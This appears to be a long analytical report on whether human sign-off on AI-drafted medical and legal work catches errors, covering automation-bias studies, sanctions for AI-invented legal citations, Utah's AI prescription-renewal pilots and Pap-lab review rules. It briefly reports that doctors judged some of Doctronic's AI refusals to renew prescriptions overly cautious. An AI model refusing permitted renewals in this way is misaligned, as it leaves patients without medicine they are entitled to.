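In the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. However, the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep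 a product that was wrong that often.

Radiologists deferred less in a recent experiment with a real language model, at least in some conditions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, gave the same wrong answer in roughly 25 to 31 percent of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave its wrong top answer in 63 to 80 percent. Some might have made the same mistake unaided, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make doctors less likely to consider diagnoses that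 aren't on it.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the first group was right in only about 62 percent of the other three. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have avoided the errors by not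 asking for advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to bad advice more directly. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65 percent).

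The result depended heavily on whether doctors thought the citations supported CORA's wrong answer. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it suggests that adding sources to a draft may not make it safe to sign. Sources help a signer who reads them skeptically, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

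The doctors in this study also committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, an advantage that a signer with a review queue usually lacks. Someone who starts from a finished draft may never form an independent opinion that could conflict with it.

Experience helps in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI added false markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were less resistant, so licensed professionals with long careers can still be misled by a machine's errors.

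### Facts missing from a draft

A signer often approves text, such as a letter or a clinical note, and some errors in text are fairly easy to find. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and other radiologists and residents caught 80 percent. GPT-4 caught 82.7 percent and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took about 25 seconds.

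Other studies found much lower rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the doctors who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate. In another study the paper cites, clinicians who had the source document beside the draft found 50.4 percent of the omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper limit.

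An omission gives the reader nothing to question. If a note lists the wrong drug allergy, the doctor may remember that the patient said something else. If the note leaves the allergy out, the doctor has to remember it unprompted or go back to the recording, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

Clinicians reject many of the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 AI drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they did not. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, and the unused ones 0.69. However, a few subtle errors, including failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. An automated checker counted the errors and may have missed some.

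The mistakes are also common enough to matter. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, programs that write a clinical note from a recorded consultation. About a third of the notes contained an error that two AI models tried and failed to refute. That number depends heavily on the standard of review. Working alone under the same strict instructions, one of the models flagged 27.8 percent of a sample and the other flagged 54.8 percent. If clinicians find only half of what is missing, many notes will still be incomplete even though, as people who sell or buy these products often point out, a clinician signs every one.

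### One error in 200

Better software will make fewer mistakes, but each may be harder to catch. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a serious error and a signer reviews 100 drafts a day. The signer will see about one error every two days. If the signer catches half of them, about one every four days gets through, or roughly 62 in a year of 250 working days.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and signers. Its first row uses an error rate of 7 percent, the share of GPT-4's draft replies to patients that researchers at Mass General Brigham judged unsafe to send unedited.

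| Drafts with a serious error | Errors in 25,000 drafts a year | Released if the signer catches 80% | Released if the signer catches 50% | Released if the signer catches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 1,750 | 350 | 875 | About 1,310 |
| 1 in 200 | 125 | 25 | About 62 | About 94 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 13 | 2 or 3 | About 6 | About 9 |

In the last row, a signer who approved everything unread would release about 13 errors a year, half as many as the best signer in the row above. Improving the software can therefore matter more than improving the review, which is a good reason to trust very reliable systems. But this holds only if somebody has measured the error rate on cases like the signer's own, and if the few remaining errors are no more harmful than the ones the better software eliminated.

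Rare errors are hard to catch partly because people stop expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had people look for objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

When errors are rare, the signer and the employer also get little feedback. In the one-in-200 example, a signer who reads everything and catches half the errors will still find none in more than a quarter of working weeks. In those weeks, a manager who looks only at rejections can't tell this signer from one who never reads, unless somebody has planted test errors in the queue.

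Careful reading also looks expensive. At two minutes a draft, the signer spends more than 13 hours for each error caught, which costs $2,000 at $150 an hour. That may be cheap if the error would have killed someone, but the employer sees the hours every day and rarely sees the benefit.

A more basic problem is that people may make the same errors that remain in the machine's work. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 percent. The pathologists ended up with the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120. In 93, their final diagnosis matched the AI's error, but most of these matches are not clear evidence of automation bias, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed a right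 diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

The pathologists therefore rarely did worse because of the AI, but they were also a poor safeguard against its mistakes. Signers add most when they tend to make different mistakes from the machine or have different information, such as from a conversation with the patient. In the mammography and Pakistani experiments, between 30 and 50 percent of the test suggestions were wrong, which gave participants much more reason to be suspicious than a signer would have in practice. So it may be too generous to assume that signers would catch half the errors of a very accurate system.

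### When people improve on the machine

Overruling a good suggestion is also a mistake. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up a right answer 17 times after seeing a wrong one from CORA, and kept a wrong answer 61 times despite correct advice. A warning to distrust the machine might have made the first mistake less common and the second more common.

Overall, the advice raised these doctors' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But Chanda and colleagues' results imply that CORA was right on 87.5 percent of the 192 questions for which three doctors had rated the citations, so doctors who simply accepted its answers might have done even better.

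*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap with an earlier model. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to the model, diagnosed up to six cases each. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access and 74 percent for those without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together still did not reliably beat the AI alone. Spitzer's team likewise found that the model outperformed every group of radiologists.

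These studies used written cases in which the model received much the same information as the doctor. In a clinic, someone has to notice that the patient is limping or seems afraid of her husband before any model can take it into account. The results are therefore more relevant to a signer who works from a screen and has never met the patient.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually helped. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, and people using it 69 percent.

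Software design can help people decide when to intervene. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The ratings direct doctors' limited attention to doubtful cases, although an error that all three models miss could still get a green light.

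Another approach is to have the AI withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in cases where the AI was wrong, this cut clinicians' false positives from 44 to 21 percent. It did not reduce missed diagnoses, which were 44 percent with the AI's answer and 46 percent without it, possibly because clinicians took the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

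### Ben Green on oversight rules

A law that requires people to check AI may give false reassurance if people are often poor at checking it. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the policies legitimize flawed systems because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

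One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. A signer who catches half the errors in the one-in-200 example stops about 62 a year, which matters to the people those errors would have affected. Green could answer that this comparison is wrong if the agency would not have adopted the system without the promise of human review. In that case, the promise also led to the 62 or so errors a year that the signer misses.

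A legal requirement can also give people something to enforce. Without the requirements that the Cigna patients are suing over, the company could have openly let software issue the denials. But Cigna also cites its doctors' involvement to defend the system, and Green warns about this use of human oversight. His demand for evidence seems right for most new systems. Several of the experiments above needed fewer than 100 doctors, so a large insurer or hospital group could test its own reviewers.

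### Madeleine Elish on blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

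A signer with 100 AI drafts a day could easily end up in that position. After a patient is harmed, the record will show that a named doctor approved the draft. It may not show that the employer set the daily target, or that half of careful doctors would have missed the error.

One objection is that professionals accept this responsibility, are paid for it and can refuse it. Another, which Scalia made, is that personal liability makes them more careful. The criminal cases over brace orders and stimulants also fit Elish's account poorly, because courts gave some of the longest sentences to the people who ran the platforms, and signers like Laksonen could have prevented the harm by looking at what they signed.

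Her argument is much stronger for the honest signer. A penalty can make someone open the file, but it may not make them catch the errors in it. Many of the Pakistani doctors still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. It would be fairer to punish a signer for not looking, or for agreeing to a workload that makes looking impossible, than for missing an error that other careful reviewers also miss. The employer chose the software and set the pace, so it should answer for the errors that get past a signer who did look.

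## Licensed sign-off on AI-drafted work in law and medicine

A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief faces much the same problem as the doctors in those experiments, but the most notorious mistake in such briefs, a citation to a case that does not exist, takes only about a minute to check. Lawyers keep filing briefs with these citations, which suggests that many of them did not check them.

### From a prompt to a signed brief

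A lawyer or a junior colleague gives a language model the facts and asks for an argument. The model returns text that looks finished and includes citations. Somebody should then look up each cited case to confirm that it exists, supports the point and is still good law. The lawyer signs the brief electronically and files it.

Rule 11 makes no exception for papers drafted with software. A lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or make a serious case for changing it. Since 1993 the rule has also normally held law firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations, as Justice Marshall had wanted in *Pavelic*.

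The American Bar Association applied lawyers' ethical duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task, but lawyers should review anything they submit to a court, including the citations, and correct any errors. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained.

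Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Hourly billing therefore pays for careful review, but under a flat fee every minute of review reduces the lawyer's profit, as it did for the debt collection firms.

### Sanctions for invented cases

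Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries from around the world by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the number involving lawyers is smaller.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family sued over a hoverboard that they said caught fire. Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan, a large injury firm, used the firm's own AI tool to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. The motion also carried the signatures of his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and a local lawyer, Taly Goody, neither of whom had read it. The federal judge in Wyoming fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

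In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the signer had also trusted a colleague. William Cranford of Butler Snow, the firm defending Alabama's former prison commissioner, drafted two motions. A partner, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and Cranford filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led their practice group and whose name was in the signature block, had not verified the citations either. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought fines and embarrassment had failed to deter other lawyers.

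These penalties came within months, much faster than in the older cases, because opposing lawyers look up the citations in a brief and complain when they can't find them. Debt collection suits usually end in a default judgment because the defendant doesn't respond, so an AI system could draft thousands of complaints with errors that nobody on the other side notices. Even in a contested case, opponents are better at finding an invented citation than at noticing that a brief left out its client's best argument, and they have no reason to mention the omission if they do notice it.

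In May 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, a law firm whose AI software helps businesses pursue unpaid bills through the small claims process, with letters for as little as £2. The software is not allowed to propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. Co-founder Philip Young said he would check every output at first and later check only a sample. Since £2 doesn't cover much of a solicitor's time, the price depends on the move to sampling.

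### Scan reports and visit notes

Hospitals mostly still have a clinician sign each AI-drafted document. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago tested software that drafts a report from an X-ray. The radiologist sees the image and the draft together, then edits the draft and signs it. Average time per report fell 15.5 percent, from 189 seconds to 160, and a peer review of 800 studies found no loss of accuracy.

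These radiologists evidently had time to look at the image in 160 seconds, unlike someone who signs drafts in bulk. But Northwestern built the tool and was studying the results. A company that pays per report and sets its prices assuming AI halves the time needed would put more pressure on its radiologists.

Clinicians also review and sign visit notes that AI scribes draft. In a randomized trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Lukac and colleagues found that one scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, while another made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the reduction was probably larger for the notes the software drafted.

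Unlike the practitioners who signed brace orders, a doctor who has just seen a patient can check the note against her memory before signing it. Money may still affect what she approves. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry that scribes inflate bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care. A doctor has little financial reason to delete an extra diagnosis that is arguably true.

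Clinicians in the study described earlier left most of the AI-drafted replies to patients unused. A doctor loses little by ignoring a draft when she can write her own reply and nobody sets a target for using the software.

### Doctronic's renewals

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. In January 2026 the state announced that the New York company Doctronic would use AI to renew Utah residents' prescriptions. State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

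The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of prescription records.
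3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
4. It either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. During the first phase, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each approval before the pharmacy receives it.

The original list had about 190 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It excluded controlled substances and injectables. The AI is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal. At $150 an hour, that would cover 96 seconds of a doctor's time if there were no other costs.

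### When the doctors stop checking

The agreement originally ended advance review after the first 250 patients, so 250 blood pressure renewals could have ended it for antidepressants too. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before advance review can end, and the office must approve the move to the next phase.

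Utah has approved similar arrangements for other companies, including Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for mental health drugs, and Nolla Health, whose AI chooses new acne treatments.

| Company | Doctors check before release | Doctors check everything afterwards | Doctors check a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% a month |
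| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

The Doctronic row combines the signed agreement with the later change. The agreement requires doctors to review every case in the second phase, but according to the company's account in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it will sample 10 percent. In August, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

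### Results of the first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations to renew. For the other 9 percent, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69 percent of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious.

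The 91 percent figure is somewhat reassuring about the reviewers, since doctors who objected to about one renewal in 11 were not approving everything unread. The 97 percent figure is less informative because a second doctor could overturn the first doctor's objections but did not check the approvals, so the procedure could only raise the approval rate. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

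If the remaining 3 percent were all unsuitable for renewal without more information, 30 such renewals would go through in every 1,000 once the AI works alone. A doctor reading 5 to 10 percent of the files would see two or three of those 30. These renewals may not be dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents and said that the company's analyses rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

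Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement on renewals has been lower, but officials said in slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The state wants companies to publish this comparison regularly, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

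Legion's targets, which require reviewers to agree with the AI more than 98 percent of the time, look odd if two careful doctors agree about nine times in ten. Reviewers who agree that often either have very easy cases or are deferring to the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presumably chose a high number to protect patients. But the company cannot advance until its reviewers reach that number, so it has a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object. Nolla's pilot has a better design in this respect. A doctor chosen by the state's medical board will oversee its reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

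### The named prescriber

A doctor's name appears on every AI renewal in Utah, even when no doctor has seen it. The office says a doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the AI. Weltman's lawyers defended their collection letters in a similar way, but Utah agreed to this arrangement in advance and published the terms.

The agreement also exempts nominal sign-off from professional discipline for the length of the pilot. Utah's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. As worded, the exemption might not cover a doctor who reads a file and makes a mistake, since that doctor has done more than supply a name.

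The office nevertheless tells the public that licensing standards for the professionals in its clinical pilots are "untouched." The state also agreed not to enforce its conduct rules against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

Patients can still sue. In its terms of service, Doctronic had claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Such coverage would probably help an injured patient more than a doctor's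 nominal sign-off, but it pays only after the harm.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision because a patient's condition, side effects and other drugs can change. They also argued that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

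The state rejected the demand for an immediate suspension the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials defended the decision by noting that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the immediate demand, but it does not justify the later phases, in which doctors no longer review every renewal.

In its May memorandum, the office argued that if the doctor's signature is already nominal in many clinics, replacing it with a thorough set of questions may do patients little harm and could even improve their care. It said that ordinary renewals often go through a queue too, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent tests or changes in health. Most states also let pharmacists issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

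Nobody knows how many human renewals are nominal, which weakens this argument. The office concedes that data on the depth of these reviews are limited. It also accepts that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals mostly treat. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient collected, but not test results showing declining kidney function or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. A doctor who reviews only what the AI gathered would miss these too.

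The office wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, but not require them to do either. It reasoned that a requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate, and that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum names metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as a drug for which kidney tests matter.

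For some riskier drugs, the office did propose compulsory checks. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state also dropped the heart rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

Other doctors' groups share the board's concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI asks about new symptoms, but how well it judges the answers is unclear. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who sits on the state's advisory group,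 worries about unclear accountability and about pilots expanding into riskier work.

Utah is already expanding its AI healthcare pilots. Nolla began offering prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October. August AI will handle refills for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Officials had about 40 more proposals when they prepared their slides for the board.

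### How far the older cases apply

As in earlier cases, the signer works through a review queue for a business that sells fast turnaround. The signer may see only what the drafting system collected, just as Gulko saw only a summary of Midland's data. Paying per item rewards fast approval whether a clerk or a language model wrote the draft.

AI drafts are often much better than the drafts in these earlier cases. Pressler & Pressler's software did not read the card agreement, and the telemarketers who filled in brace orders had no interest in whether the patient needed a brace. Doctronic's AI asks relevant medical questions and hands more than a quarter of cases to a doctor. An AI company with honest aims also doesn't need the signer to overlook a lie, as DMERx's executives did when they shaped their template to mislead Medicare.

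Unlike the brace suppliers, an AI company doesn't need to bribe anyone. Cigna and the debt collection firms didn't need to either, since their reviewers were ordinary employees. An AI company can also loosen its standards without pressing individual doctors to approve more. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. That may be good for patients, but Cerebral had to phone individual clinicians to pursue the same kind of change.

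AI systems can also keep far better records. Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision and report each month how often doctors disagreed with the AI. Outsiders had to sue or subpoena Pressler & Pressler and DMERx to learn anything comparable. The logs help only if someone outside the company reads them, as Utah has begun to do.

A model's mistakes can also be less scattered than a tired clerk's. If it gets one drug interaction wrong, it may repeat the mistake for every patient who takes those two drugs. A repeated mistake is easier to find than an isolated one, and one correction can fix every instance. Until someone finds it, though, it can do much more harm than one bad doctor could, and reviewers who have the same misunderstanding won't catch it.

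The older cases seem to be a good guide to how businesses will treat the signer, but a poor guide to how often the draft will be wrong. The error rate matters because an approval given without thought is easier to defend when the draft is better.

### What the signature adds when the AI is better

The experiments on checking suggest that a signer who is less accurate than the AI, and has no information it lacks, may add little accuracy. The signature can still give an injured person someone to hold responsible, but Utah's example shows that insurance and a contract can provide much of that accountability.

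That leaves little reason to pay a professional just to click "approve". A state could drop the signature requirement for tasks where independent tests show that the AI is reliable, and send professionals only the doubtful cases. Doctronic's design moves in this direction, but keeping a doctor's name on each renewal makes it hard to see how much has changed.

### Licenses, income and jobs

Suppose a service like Doctronic receives 10,000 renewal requests a month. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 1,670 hours, or ten full-time doctors. If doctors instead handled the 2,800 requests that the AI passes on and checked a sample of up to 720 of the 7,200 it approves, the work would take about 590 hours at ten minutes each, or three and a half doctors. If the AI also stopped making the referrals that doctors considered overly cautious, the service would need fewer than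 three.

A law that required only a name on every renewal would preserve even less work. One doctor could sign all 7,200 and collect the fee just for holding a license, like the supervisors whom some nurse practitioners pay monthly and who never read a chart. Such a rule might protect a few license holders while doing almost nothing for patients or the doctors who used to review renewals.

Utah's officials expect a better outcome for doctors. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, said that automating routine renewals could give providers more time for complex cases. This is plausible in Utah, where many areas have too few doctors. Cheaper renewals may also bring in patients who would otherwise go without their medicine, and some of them will need a doctor. In the calculation above, most of the remaining hours go to cases that the AI could not settle, which call for more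 judgment than routine ones.

Law may keep more of its review work for now, because Rule 11 imposes a duty of inquiry for every filing and has no equivalent of Utah's sampling phase. If lawyers read what they sign, their reading limits AI's speed, as Curl and colleagues describe, and clients pay to preserve both legal jobs and human judgment. But a lawyer who signs without reading can cover the output of a whole department, and clients still pay for the review even though nobody did it.

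## Volume caps, time logs and audit samples

A client who pays for a lawyer's review can rarely tell whether it took place, and a patient can't tell whether a doctor read an AI-drafted note before signing it. A regulator can limit how much one person approves in a day, inspect time logs, or have someone recheck a sample of approved items. Most American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer are subject to all three checks, so they offer unusually good evidence of how the checks work and how people get around them.

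### Pap mills

In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognize abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope. A pathologist has to confirm abnormal findings, but usually no doctor looks at a slide that the cytotechnologist calls negative. If the cytotechnologist misses abnormal cells, the woman gets a normal result and no treatment.

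In articles published on November 2 and December 29, 1987, The Wall Street Journal exposed laboratories that read Pap tests badly (*The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, 1989). In the documentary *The Pap Test* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the pathologist Jared Schwartz says that a few laboratories were doing "almost criminal work." Some of the busiest were known as Pap mills. Their technologists read four times as many specimens as experts recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*, and some companies paid by the specimen.

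Central Pathology, a California laboratory, processed about 2,600 smears a day. It required full-time cytotechnologists to read 100 slides a day and paid them $1 for each extra case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests*. The state closed the laboratory in 1989 and accused it of issuing results for slides that were blank or held too few cells. The company denied the accusation.

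California already capped the number of slides a laboratory could require a cytotechnologist to read at 75 a day, but cytotechnologists could volunteer to read more. As the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* explained in 1988, many laboratories therefore paid by the slide, which gave employees a financial reason to volunteer.

### One hundred slides in eight hours

Congress passed a stricter laboratory law in 1988. The resulting rule on smears, 42 C.F.R. 493.1274, is quite detailed, and CMS (2025) sets it out in guidance for inspectors:

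- **Cap.** Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, or finish those 100 in less than eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener and reconsider it every six months.
- **Log.** The laboratory must record how many slides each person examined each day and how many hours it took.
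- **Audit.** A qualified colleague must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that cytotechnologists called negative before the laboratory reports them. The choice must be random but include some high-risk patients, and screeners should not know which slides will be chosen.

The supervisor uses the audit results to set each person's limit, so someone who misses too much should get fewer slides. The cap covers voluntary work, which closes California's loophole, and the laboratory may not use 100 slides as a performance target. But Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist at Cleveland Clinic Laboratories, wrote that some laboratories instead encourage staff to meet "expectations", which are usually legal because they vary by person and set no daily minimum (Elsheikh, 2015).

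Laboratories that employ only pathologists qualified as supervisors are exempt from the 10 percent re-examination, although they need some other program for finding errors. The exemption covers the most highly qualified readers, but the cases of doctors who signed unread orders don't suggest that higher qualifications make checking unnecessary.

Inspection reports show how the logs can fail. At an Indianapolis laboratory described in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2021), the manager counted the cases that the supervisor had reported and calculated how long they should have taken, so the hours would have looked reasonable however fast the supervisor worked. At a urology practice in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two supervisors who screened urine samples had recorded neither the number of slides nor their hours since 2022, according to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024).

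In both places, the inspectors also looked at the slides. They disagreed with two of 385 negative Pap cases in Indianapolis and three of 520 negative urine cases in Lancaster, and four of those five slides were too poor to interpret. Poor records therefore don't prove that slides were misread. A few inspections also can't establish a national compliance rate, although serious enforcement action seems to be rare. According to the CDC, federal regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1 percent of the total.

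### Counting slides that a machine has screened

In 2003 and 2008, the FDA approved machines that scan a slide and pick out the parts most likely to contain abnormal cells, called fields of view. The cytotechnologist looks at these and, if they look normal, can report a negative result without examining the rest of the slide.

Laboratories counted these slides towards the cap in different ways until the FDA published a method in 2010. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) summarized the method for federal advisers.

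| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine's fields of view | Half a slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
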